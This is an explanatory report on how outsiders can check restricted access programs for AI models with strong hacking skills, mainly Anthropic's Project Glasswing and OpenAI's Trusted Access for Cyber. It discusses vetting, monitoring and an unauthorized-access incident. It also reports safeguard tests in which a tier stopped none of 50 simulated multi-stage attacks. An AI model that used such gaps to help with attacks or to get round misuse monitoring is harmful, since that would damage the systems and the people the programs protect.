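# Checking restricted AI access programs from outside without revealing who takes part

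## What restricted access programs are and what outsiders want to check

A restricted access program gives a dangerous capability only to vetted people or organizations, either before general release or in place of it. Governments have long used such programs to control dangerous pathogens, weapons technology and classified work. By 2026 developers of artificial intelligence (AI) were using them too, for models that are good at breaking into software. A program's participants are the people and organizations it admits. An outsider is anyone without access to its records, including the general public, a regulator without special powers, or an organization that applied and was rejected.

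Developers often don't disclose participants' names. Outsiders hear that a program protects important systems, chooses its participants fairly and stops abuse, but they have no obvious way to check these claims.

### Why a developer would hold a capability back

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to break in, steal data or shut a system down. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw. Finding vulnerabilities used to take skilled people weeks. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, describes how Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, finds them. Someone gives the model a program and a short instruction. The model analyzes the code, identifies possible weak points and tests each one. It then produces a written report and a working exploit.

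That report is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. The software's maker needs the exploit to confirm the flaw is real and decide what to fix first, but an attacker can build the same exploit into malware. A defender's request and an attacker's can be identical, so a filter on requests will let some attackers through or turn some defenders away. The alternative is to vet the people who ask.

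The argument for giving defenders the model first is that they can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. An attacker who finds a flaw can use it until users install the fix. If the software's maker finds it first, it can write the fix before anyone else knows and publish the two together. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can search the same code at the same speed, and they need only one flaw that nobody has fixed yet. CEPA, a policy institute, has argued for equipping trusted defenders "faster than adversaries can adapt". Anthropic started its own program, Project Glasswing, because it expected such capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June 2026 the company expected AI this powerful to be widely available from other providers within six to 12 months, according to Reuters'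 *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that the head start works. Mosk compared the firms that Anthropic had named as early participants with Chinese firms, which could not get the model. Firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a starting rate of 1.4%. However, the number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share fell mostly because the firms disclosed more flaws. This is good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that attacks became rarer. The firms were also far from a random sample, since Anthropic chose them.

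Some security experts doubt that the capability is special enough to restrict. *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (Ortutay, 2026) reported on a letter from more than 100 experts asking the US government to lift an order against two newer Anthropic models. They called the company's Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and many of them regularly used other models for the same work. Test results that Mosk collected point to a real but short-lived gap. On a US government test of exploit writing, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, one of the most capable Chinese models. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese models matched US models released only four to seven months earlier. A restricted access program therefore gives its participants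 a head start of months, and its value depends on who they are.

### The differential access proposal

A 2025 proposal describes how a developer might shape access to AI with advanced hacking skills so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do, an approach it calls "differential access". Under the proposal, the developer scores the model's skill in each area from 0 (none) to 6 (equal to a well-resourced state) and uses the highest score. The developer then sets a goal, such as reducing flaws in open-source software, identifies which defenders could help meet it, and picks one of three approaches.

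*Promote access* suits modest capabilities, roughly those that open-source models already have. The developer releases the model openly, or offers early access and discounts so that more defenders adopt it.

*Manage access* suits the middle of the scale. The developer checks users' identities and sorts them into tiers. In the proposal's example, the maker of a major operating system gets the model with very few safeguards. A vetted researcher can use it to write an exploit that demonstrates a flaw, but not to plan a campaign against a named target. Everyone else gets a version with safeguards against both uses.

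*Deny by default* is for capabilities that would give a criminal group the powers of a state. Only a few defenders get access, after background checks and under constant monitoring. The developer may even keep the model in-house and offer simulated attacks as a service.

The proposal sorts defenders by criticality, which is how much other people depend on them, and maturity, which is how well they can use the tool and keep it safe. Organizations that score high on both, such as Apple, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, are "keystone defenders". "Low-maturity critical actors", such as many power and water operators, are just as critical but lack the staff or modern equipment. "Force multipliers" are independent researchers, academics and others who are less critical but skilled at finding flaws in what everybody uses. The first two groups have priority over force multipliers. Force multipliers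 would also be among the first to lose managed access if a model became much more dangerous, because they are numerous and hard to supervise.

A low-maturity critical actor, such as a utility with decades-old control systems and nobody who understands AI, may be unable to use a powerful model. The proposed remedy is to give access to the companies that supply and guard the utility instead. This is sensible, but even a complete list of participants would then not show which utilities are protected.

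The proposal lists several drawbacks of restriction. Tiers can widen the gap between rich and poor defenders and may lead to lawsuits. Tight limits can also leave defenders behind if a hostile state builds or steals an equally good model, which the proposal calls an "offensive overhang". Many security researchers value openness and may resent a system that favors some of them, so developers should be open about how they choose.

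### Three claims and the evidence for them

*Coverage* is how far the participants include those whose protection matters most, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Proving it requires a count of all such organizations, including those outside the program. Anthropic told Reuters which industries its new participants came from, and estimated that a big attack on partner organizations could affect more than 100 million people. That estimate is a reason to protect the participants, but it doesn't show how many equally important organizations are still waiting. Better evidence would be the share of critical operators in each sector that take part or rely on a supplier that does, based on a list drawn up by someone other than the developer. The public needs this evidence because it bears the harm when a hospital or a water supply fails, and sector regulators need it to know where to send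 help.

The dispute also extends to program size. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* contrasts Anthropic's roughly fifty early participants with the thousands of vetted defenders to whom OpenAI offered a somewhat weaker model. The contrast implies that limiting access to a handful of large customers leaves the rest of critical infrastructure under-defended. A larger program could also leave gaps, since thousands of researchers could all be looking at the same popular software.

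*Fairness* means treating similar applicants alike under stated criteria and letting them contest a refusal. Exclusion can put outsiders at a disadvantage. Mosk found that outside researchers who earn money by reporting flaws, and who had no access to Mythos Preview, reported about half as many flaws in the participating firms' code after the launch. They moved on to other companies' software. To check fairness, an excluded organization would want to see criteria set before the decisions, admission rates among similarly qualified applicants, the reasons for refusals, and a record of appeal outcomes. A competition authority would want the same evidence, because a developer may be choosing among its own customers and rivals. The differential access proposal suggests that a third party could run admissions in that situation.

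Fairness can be harder to judge when a developer invites its participants, because there are no refused applicants to compare them with. It can also be harder to judge when the developer isn't the only one choosing. In June 2026, OpenAI limited a new model to customers approved by the US administration, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). A company that failed to get in might not know where to complain.

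*Misuse controls* are the vetting, contract terms, monitoring and sanctions meant to stop participants or intruders from doing harm with the capability. They are probably the hardest of the three to prove, because a program may report zero incidents either because there was no misuse or because its monitoring missed it. Convincing evidence would include tests with staged misuse, showing how much of it the monitors caught and how quickly. The program would also report how many accounts it suspended, why, and how long each abuse lasted. Security regulators need this evidence, as do companies whose software the participants could attack. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) cited a source who said that a few people in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the program.

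Closer monitoring has a drawback for participants because logs of what they ask a model can contain customer data and details of their own defenses, which they would rather not have anyone else keep. Developers that compete for customers also have a commercial reason to monitor less.

### Reasons to hide the participants, and objections

An attacker who cannot break into the developer of a dangerous model can try to steal a login from the least careful participant. In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), Justin Beals, who runs the security startup Strike Graph, warned that organizations cleared to use such tools "become high-value targets". A complete list of participants would also show an attacker which hospitals are not in the program, and those are more likely to have flaws that nobody has found. For commercial reasons,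 a company may not want customers to know that it is looking for serious flaws in its products, and a developer may not want competitors to see its client list. When Anthropic declined to name the organizations it was adding in June 2026, Reuters reported no reason.

These arguments make a decent case for hiding some names and a weaker one for hiding all of them. Microsoft is a target whether or not it appears on a list, but a listing might draw attackers' attention to a small water utility for the first time. Attackers could also learn much about who is unprotected only from a complete or nearly complete list.

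Some participants make their membership public. *Oxide joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Spring, 2026) announced on the company's own website that Oxide, a computer maker, had joined, and IBM also announced its membership. These firms evidently decided that the publicity was worth the exposure. Their announcements give outsiders an unrepresentative picture of who takes part, because a technology company, unlike a water utility, gains customers by advertising its security work.

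Other names get out without anyone's consent. Capital Brief relayed a Financial Times report that NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency and the companies Okta, Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom had received access. If reporters can learn this, a foreign intelligence service presumably can too, and then the secrecy mainly keeps the public uninformed. Beals similarly concluded from his own warning that "opacity is not a security strategy".

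Secrecy also makes it harder to find out whether a program works. Mosk wanted to compare participants with other large firms outside China, but had to end the comparison in May 2026 because any of those firms might have been an unnamed participant after the June expansion. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) makes a related argument for broader programs, in which more kinds of organization can report reproducible results.

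Confidentiality can cover what participants learn as well as their names. According to Quartz (2026), Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic US congressman, argued that no organization should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks.

Another complaint is about secret rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) discusses the US government's unpublished framework for reviewing advanced AI models, which big companies had read but most open-source developers had not. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a similar problem with the government's "trusted partner" program, which companies were eager to join but outsiders knew little about. None of the reasons for hiding participants justifies secret rules, because admission criteria can be public without exposing any participant, although a developer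 might reasonably withhold details of how it detects misuse.

### Five ways to inform outsiders

A developer has several options between publishing a full list of participants and asking outsiders to trust it. It can publish its rules, stating in advance who qualifies, what participants may do and how a refused applicant can appeal. It can issue an aggregate report, which gives totals or rates without naming participants. It can obtain an attestation, a signed statement in which a reviewer who has seen the records confirms a specific claim about them. It can submit to closed oversight, in which a body bound to secrecy, such as a legislative committee or a cleared auditor, inspects the full records. Or it can offer a cryptographic proof. The developer first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes a record without revealing it, and outsiders can then verify a claim about the hidden record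 by calculation. Anthropic has already used commitments for another purpose, publishing cryptographic hashes of flaws that had not yet been fixed.

### An invented program

A made-up program helps to show how much each of these could tell an outsider. It receives 1,000 applications and admits 200.

| | Applied | Admitted | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 700 | 170 | 24.3% |
| Small firms | 300 | 30 | 10.0% |
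| All applicants | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% |

Three of the 200 participants are water utilities.

A large firm's chance of admission is almost two and a half times a small firm's. If the developer had chosen applicants at random, small firms would have received about 60 places, and the chance of their receiving 30 or fewer would have been less than one in a million. Luck therefore doesn't explain the gap, but something other than bias might. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) made security requirements a condition of entry, and if the invented program did the same, a smaller share of small firms would probably pass. To check for bias, an excluded small firm would need the admission rates for large and small applicants that met the requirements, which are not in the table.

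Nobody can judge whether three water utilities is a lot without knowing how many utilities there are, how many people they serve and whether their suppliers take part. But a total this small can still help identify a participant. If two of the three announce that they have joined, anyone who sees the published total knows that exactly one remains unnamed. In a country with only a few utilities big enough to qualify, an attacker could make a good guess at which one it is.

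## Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, starting with about 50. Six months later it merged the project with its Cyber Verification Program, which takes applications and has published entry rules. Outsiders can now see who is eligible, but they still depend mostly on Anthropic to learn what participants have achieved and whether anyone has abused the model.

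### From invitations to applications

At the launch on April 7, Anthropic named 11 partners. Seven were large technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom. The others were JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and two security firms, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations, which it described only as builders or maintainers of critical software. The company offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and promised a public report within 90 days. It suggested that an independent body of companies and public agencies might eventually take over the work.

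The report came after 45 days, on May 22. On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. The new group included organizations in power, water, healthcare and communications, which Anthropic said "weren't well represented" in the first group.

A US export control directive suspended access to the next version, Mythos 5, in June, but by August Anthropic was offering it more widely than before. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, dated August 21, announced that Anthropic had added the model to Claude Security, its code-scanning tool, and that partners' security products would soon include it too. This could extend the model's benefits to companies outside the program. Anthropic also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

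The merger followed on October 6, with Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The older Cyber Verification Program had let vetted security professionals use Anthropic's less capable models with fewer safeguards. The new one has three tiers, all including Mythos models. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) started a separate program that sends engineers and threat research to the defenders of power grids, water systems and transportation. The company conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

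In November, Anthropic added a newer model, Mythos 5.2, to the tiers. On November 30, US public agencies got separate access to it through an Amazon cloud service for government work, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

### The three tiers

The current rules are on a help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

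| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorized break-in tests of critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Evidence | Proof of identity, description of security work | Also proof of testing experience, such as certifications or a redacted report | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and what the applicant can't do with Red Team Access |
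| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and the US government |
| Users per organization | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An independent researcher can apply for Defense Access with a government photo ID and a paid subscription. In April, by contrast, Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available.

Organizations must also confirm that they protect their accounts. For Defense Access, that means multi-factor login and replacing access keys at least every seven days. The two higher tiers add background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Applicants vouch for these measures themselves. As part of its evidence, an in-house testing team can submit an outside auditor's certificate or other documents, such as a section of its annual report.

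Anthropic prohibits some uses in every tier, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Its automated safeguards enforce these prohibitions only in part. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic tested the safeguards on simulated multi-stage attacks. On its generally available model, they stopped every attempt at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 of 50. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34 of 50 attacks, the same success rate as with no safeguards.

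Red Team Access still blocks some actions as they happen, such as deploying ransomware. But for most other attacks, the tier relies on vetting and monitoring, and the test measured neither. A more informative test would measure how often Anthropic catches a participant who has a genuine testing business and attacks a target without permission. An outsider also can't repeat the test without getting into the tier.

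Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data for monitoring, and by default its staff can review automated warnings. The help page gives no retention period. Organizations already exempt from data retention for Anthropic's strongest models can use the program internally without data retention. Anthropic is also preparing a system that will let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control. These exceptions address participants' concerns about sensitive logs, but they make a general statement such as "we monitor for misuse" harder to interpret. Publishing the share of participants with an exemption would help, and would not identify anyone.

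### Refusals and early participants

A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Anthropic describes no appeal process and doesn't promise to give reasons. It can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and anyone who loses access that way has no independent person to appeal to.

The October version of the page, also titled Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), listed reasons the company might refuse an applicant, including the applicant's main business, difficulty confirming who the applicant was, and the risk that a government could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic was also more cautious about firms that mainly served military, intelligence or police customers. The newer version omits this list but gives much more detail about the evidence an applicant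 needs. Applicants can therefore prepare better than in October, but if refused, they have less information about the possible reasons.

According to the earlier version, the roughly 200 Glasswing participants would move into Specialized Access, the tier with the fewest restrictions, without needing new approval for current models. New applicants for that tier must show that they have authority to test systems such as power grids and that a lower tier isn't enough. Some early participants would probably pass, since Anthropic worked with the US government on the June expansion and set security requirements for the organizations that joined then. But a software foundation or a chip maker doesn't obviously fit the tier's description, and a competitor that applies today must meet a standard that the early participants may not have met.

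Anthropic reviews each application in this tier "in collaboration with the US government" but doesn't say whether the government can veto one, so a refused applicant may not know who turned it down. This matters most to foreign organizations. For example, a European grid operator's testing team could have its application decided by US officials who have no duty to explain their decision.

### Complaints from those left out

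In the first rounds, most excluded organizations had no published criteria to cite. The April announcement told open-source maintainers how to apply but did not tell banks or utilities. After the launch, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting about the risks. Financial institutions meanwhile "pushed for access", according to Reuters. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners.

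European banks also wanted the model, and OpenAI and the French company Mistral offered major organizations their own alternatives, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*. These accounts show demand, but not whether Anthropic turned anyone away or how it chose between similar banks. Outsiders could not easily have told an unfair selection from a shortage of places.

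Regulators were responsible for systems whose flaws they might not hear about. Tech Brew relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic would brief the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system. A briefing gives regulators more information than the public gets, but it falls short of closed oversight because the company decides what to present and the regulators don't inspect the records.

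### An attack that could affect 100 million people

In June, Anthropic's main evidence for coverage was its estimate that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic published no method or definition of "affect", and nobody can repeat the estimate without the partners' names.

"Most" of 150 organizations is at least 76, and 76 times 100 million is 7.6 billion, not far below the world's population. The groups of people must overlap heavily, as they would if many of the partners make software that the same people use, so the figures can't be added up to give a number of people protected.

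A typical water utility or hospital serves far fewer than 100 million people, so such organizations either fall outside Anthropic's "most" or aren't the kind of participant it had in mind. Anthropic said that many of the new partners were vendors whose code many other organizations rely on. If the water-industry participants are mainly vendors, the program may protect many utilities indirectly while admitting few or none of them. Outsiders can't tell whether this is the case, because Anthropic listed the industries but not the number of participants in each.

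In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that "hundreds of thousands" of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The 200 participants were at most 0.1% of that. That percentage understates their importance, since a single fix by Microsoft can protect a huge number of computers, but it suggests how much the program left to others. Since October, critical infrastructure operators of any size, including regional hospitals and municipal utilities, have been able to apply for Defense Access.

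### Counting the flaws

Anthropic has published several totals for the flaws its models found. The first, in its May report, was more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. In October, Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported much larger figures. Anthropic also runs a public dashboard for flaws its models find in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, checks that dashboard and keeps its own count, most recently in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

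| Figure | Who produced it | Could an outsider recompute it? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by May | Participants, with Anthropic adding up the total | No |
| At least 129,000 verified flaws, April to July | Some of the participants, in a survey | No |
| True impact at least five times higher | Anthropic | No |
| 5,500 more flaws in open-source software, April to October | Anthropic | Partly, as it reveals the details |
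| 94.2% of reviewed open-source findings valid | Security firms that Anthropic engaged | Partly, as Anthropic reveals the details |
| 629 open-source flaws patched by November 2 | Anthropic | Partly, from public code |
| 442 published flaws that credit Anthropic, by November 9 | VulnCheck | Yes |

The number of flaws rated high or critical rose from 10,000 in May to more than 33,000 in October, a little over three times as many, while the number of participants quadrupled. The October figure of 129,000 is not comparable to the May total because it includes flaws of every severity.

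Anthropic claims that the true impact is at least five times higher, on the grounds that the survey reached only a limited number of partners. If a fifth of the partners answered and the rest found as many flaws each, multiplying by five would be reasonable. But partners with impressive results may have been more willing to answer. To check the multiplier, an outsider would need at least the number of respondents and the range of their answers.

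The severity ratings are also uncertain. By May, the outside firms, and Anthropic in a few cases, had checked 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws but only 62.4% as high or critical. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a similar pattern in September. Among findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Outsiders don't know whether participants rated their own flaws or accepted the model's ratings. If participants accepted the model's ratings, the 33,000 figure is probably too high.

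A few participants and testers have published results under their own names, which makes those results easier to assess. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla's number is more convincing because Firefox's code is public and the company reported fixes as well as finds. Both companies chose to publish, so their results may not be typical.

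Data on fixes across the whole program is mostly missing. Fewer than half of the partners in the October survey disclosed how many flaws they had patched, according to Todd. Security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained about the shortage of fixes in June, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. Anthropic's defense was that publishing a partner's unfixed flaws would put users at risk. This is a good reason to withhold technical details, but publishing the total number of flaws found and fixed in each industry would help an attacker very little.

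### The public ledger

For open-source software, Anthropic's dashboard gives outsiders a ledger of commitments, one for each flaw, as well as totals. According to *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic writes a document that contains the flaw's location, its severity, a description and the steps to reproduce it. Anthropic then publishes a hash of the document, which is a short code computed with a standard formula, SHA-3-512. Even a small change to the document would produce a completely different hash.

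After Anthropic tells the software's maintainers, it adds the severity ratings to the ledger entry. When the disclosure window closes, it reveals the project and, in most cases, the document. Anyone can then run the formula on the document and compare the result with the published code. If they match, Anthropic hasn't rewritten the finding since publishing the code.

This is a real but narrow check on tampering. A false report would also produce a valid hash. The commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the code appeared, so a skeptic has to save copies of the ledger to know what it contained on a given date. Anthropic also decides what to enter. On November 2 the ledger held 7,349 entries, while the dashboard showed 37,966 possible flaws.

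That larger number includes everything the models flagged, before any human review. Outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the findings, about 17%, and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%) as real. The confirmed findings include duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. This review resembles an attestation, although Anthropic chose the firms and publishes the results itself. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, nearly two thirds of them without an outside firm's check.

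VulnCheck's recounts show that outsiders can find discrepancies in a partial record. In September, VulnCheck researcher Garrity found that the dashboard counted 421 flaws as patched, while the main ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Two separate lists of official vulnerability records didn't match the ledger either. He concluded that the figures "just don't reconcile". By November the gap had grown, with 629 patched on the dashboard and 217 fixed in the ledger. Delay may explain part of the gap, since Anthropic keeps many entries sealed after reporting them, but outsiders can't confirm this.

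Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's November claims with the dashboard and concluded that some of the criticism was valid and some was based on a misreading of Anthropic's numbers. He also pointed out that only the open-source work is measurable from outside. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and quietly fixes it, nothing appears in the ledger. The most open part of Anthropic's reporting therefore covers its own scanning and reveals little about what its participants do with the model.

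Even so, the ledger has made errors easier to find. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a May post to a public mailing list, records the first totals of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. Copies like this let anyone calculate that the patched share had doubled from about 6% to 12% by November. That month Anthropic lowered three of its totals and explained publicly that many reported flaws were duplicates. Outsiders could not find a similar mistake in the survey of participants.

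### What participants may say

Confidentiality agreements initially limited what participants could share. In May, Anthropic revised them to let participants share findings and best practices with security teams elsewhere, regulators and the public, Tech Brew reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. A spokeswoman said partners had asked for the original restrictions and the company had adapted them "as the program has matured". The change came amid pressure from Congress, including Josh Gottheimer's objection to such restrictions.

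The restrictions mattered because companies often use the same software components. A bank that finds a flaw in a shared component may be able to protect hundreds of organizations that never had access to Mythos. The new terms reportedly allow the bank to warn them but don't require it to, so a participant can still keep quiet to protect its reputation. The low response to Anthropic's question about patches suggests that many participants would rather say little.

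### The April unauthorized access

The best-known failure of the program's misuse controls is the unauthorized access on launch day, which a source revealed to Bloomberg in April. The intruders got in through a vendor, so careful vetting of participants wouldn't have been enough to keep them out.

Anthropic did not mention the case in its May 22 progress report or its June 2 announcement of 150 new participants, although both discussed the danger of the model falling into the wrong hands. Outsiders could not learn from these documents who discovered the access, how long it lasted or what an investigation found.

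How Anthropic learned of the intrusion is especially important for judging its controls. If its monitors had caught the intruders before Bloomberg's source spoke, the case would be partly reassuring, because the monitoring worked even though the vetting failed. If the company first heard about it from journalists, its monitoring missed people who were using its most closely guarded model, and there could be other cases that no source has reported.

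The October security requirements address part of the problem. Short-lived access keys and stronger logins make a stolen account less useful, and the higher tiers limit how many people can use the model. But these rules apply to participants, and Anthropic would need equally strict ones for its vendors. Anthropic's dashboard tracks thousands of software flaws but has no count of suspended accounts or detected intrusions.

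## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. By September it had approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces, about ten times the number of Glasswing participants in June. Much of the program is open to applications, and anyone can read the terms participants accept. But OpenAI doesn't publish refusal rates, and its support staff can't tell refused applicants what the checks found.

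### From identity checks to tiers

The program began with two routes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Individuals who verified their identity could use OpenAI's models for security work with fewer interruptions. Teams that wanted a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only group. OpenAI automated the identity check for individuals, which let it admit large numbers of people quickly.

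An identity check doesn't show what someone intends to do, so a criminal with a genuine passport and no record would probably pass. The check is more useful afterwards, because OpenAI can trace misuse to a real person and make it harder for that person to return under another name. OpenAI concedes on its application form that its checks won't prevent all misuse.

In April, OpenAI added higher tiers for users who could show they were defenders. The highest tiers offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security requests, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The program is now part of a product line called Daybreak, and in August the company reorganized it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives participants general-purpose models with fewer safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds specialized hacking models.

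OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models carry out requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, completed 95.0% of the requests, while the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access completed 2.0%. Because the Red model refuses few of these requests, safety depends heavily on whom OpenAI admits and how well it monitors them.

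In November, OpenAI added a separate approval step for its newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it first offered to a small group of Red customers. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that researchers had used the model to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI planned to extend access to all Red customers within weeks, but it still required the separate approval on November 30.

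| | Blue, for individuals | Blue, for organizations | Red | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Adults with a paid plan | Organizations | Organizations, and a few individuals "as an exception" | Red organizations with a separate approval |
| Checks | Identity | Business identity, then OpenAI's internal review | As for Blue, with stronger verification | A further decision by OpenAI |
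| Login security | Hardware security key | Set during onboarding | Company-wide single sign-on | Also a list of permitted network addresses, by default |

### How many participants there are

OpenAI's figures don't show how fast the program has grown. In April the company said it was expanding to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces. The 2,000 can't be compared directly with the "hundreds" of teams, because a company may have several workspaces and a team isn't necessarily an organization. "Thousands" of people could mean 3,000 in both months, or 3,000 in April and 9,000 in September.

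The September total, which seems to be the latest, also combines the Blue and Red tiers, so the number of organizations with the most dangerous models could be far smaller. In June, CyberMaterial reported that only about 30 partners had the updated version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, then OpenAI's specialized hacking model. Publishing a separate total for each tier would show how many organizations have the most dangerous models without identifying any of them.

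### What participants agree to

An organization applies by submitting an intake form with its identity, a main contact, its relationship with OpenAI and its planned use of the models. The person signing confirms that the answers are accurate, that they have authority to sign, and that they will report any changes in writing. False information is a material breach of contract. OpenAI calls these statements attestations, but the applicant makes them about itself. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the identity-verification company Persona then handles the business check, after which OpenAI reviews the applicant's "eligibility and suitability".

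The terms limit participants to authorized, defensive work by their own staff. They give OpenAI no explicit right to audit a participant's premises or records, although it can demand more documents as a condition of continued access. OpenAI relies more on monitoring how participants use its models, which is harder when it has agreed not to retain a customer's data. In April, it warned that customers with such agreements might face limits on the more permissive models. To use GPT-6 Cyber, these customers generally have to set up a system called Private Safety Processing. The onboarding guide doesn't explain what OpenAI can see through this system, so outsiders can't tell how much monitoring remains.

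A participant must notify OpenAI immediately if it suspects that someone has used its access without permission or for an unapproved purpose. The terms don't require OpenAI to pass the report to a regulator, the public or the owner of the system under attack. If a third party brings a claim over prohibited use of a participant's login, the participant must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual limits on the participant's liability. This gives participants a strong incentive to protect their logins, but it may also make them hesitate to report a breach, because the report could be used against them.

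OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund, "in its sole discretion", to protect its services or its business. The terms provide no appeal. They also have no rule on whether either side may name the other or whether participants may share the flaws they find, so any such limits would come from the general services agreement. OpenAI has said it wants participants to "share what they discover", but the terms don't require it.

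Extra terms for government participants prohibit offensive operations and allow only defensive work within an approved scope. Outsiders would find compliance especially hard to check, since a government may classify the work.

### Which participants are public

In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies that had signed up. Eight were financial firms, including Bank of America, Citi and Goldman Sachs, and most of the others were technology or security companies, such as Cisco and CrowdStrike. In August, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) named 16 partners that could use the models in their own products and services. Five companies were on both lists, so the lists name 28 companies in all, none of which is a power company, a water utility or a hospital.

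The lists probably understate OpenAI's work with such organizations. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support, and aimed to have participants use it within six months. Priority went to US defenders with few resources, including water systems, grid operators, local governments and community banks. OpenAI also held a meeting of utility companies from 40 states and the District of Columbia that together serve more than half of the US population, but it didn't say how many of them were participants in the program. When the six months end in March 2027, OpenAI could publish how many water systems used the subsidy and how many people they serve.

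### Government testers

In April, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, to evaluate its capabilities and safeguards. Two days before announcing this, OpenAI told reporters that it wasn't currently offering the model to US government agencies, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The company evidently treated testing as separate from ordinary participation in the program.

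Such tests can show whether a user can trick the model into helping with a prohibited attack, but not whether OpenAI has admitted the right users. A model could pass every test even if a criminal group held an approved account or OpenAI had turned away qualified hospitals.

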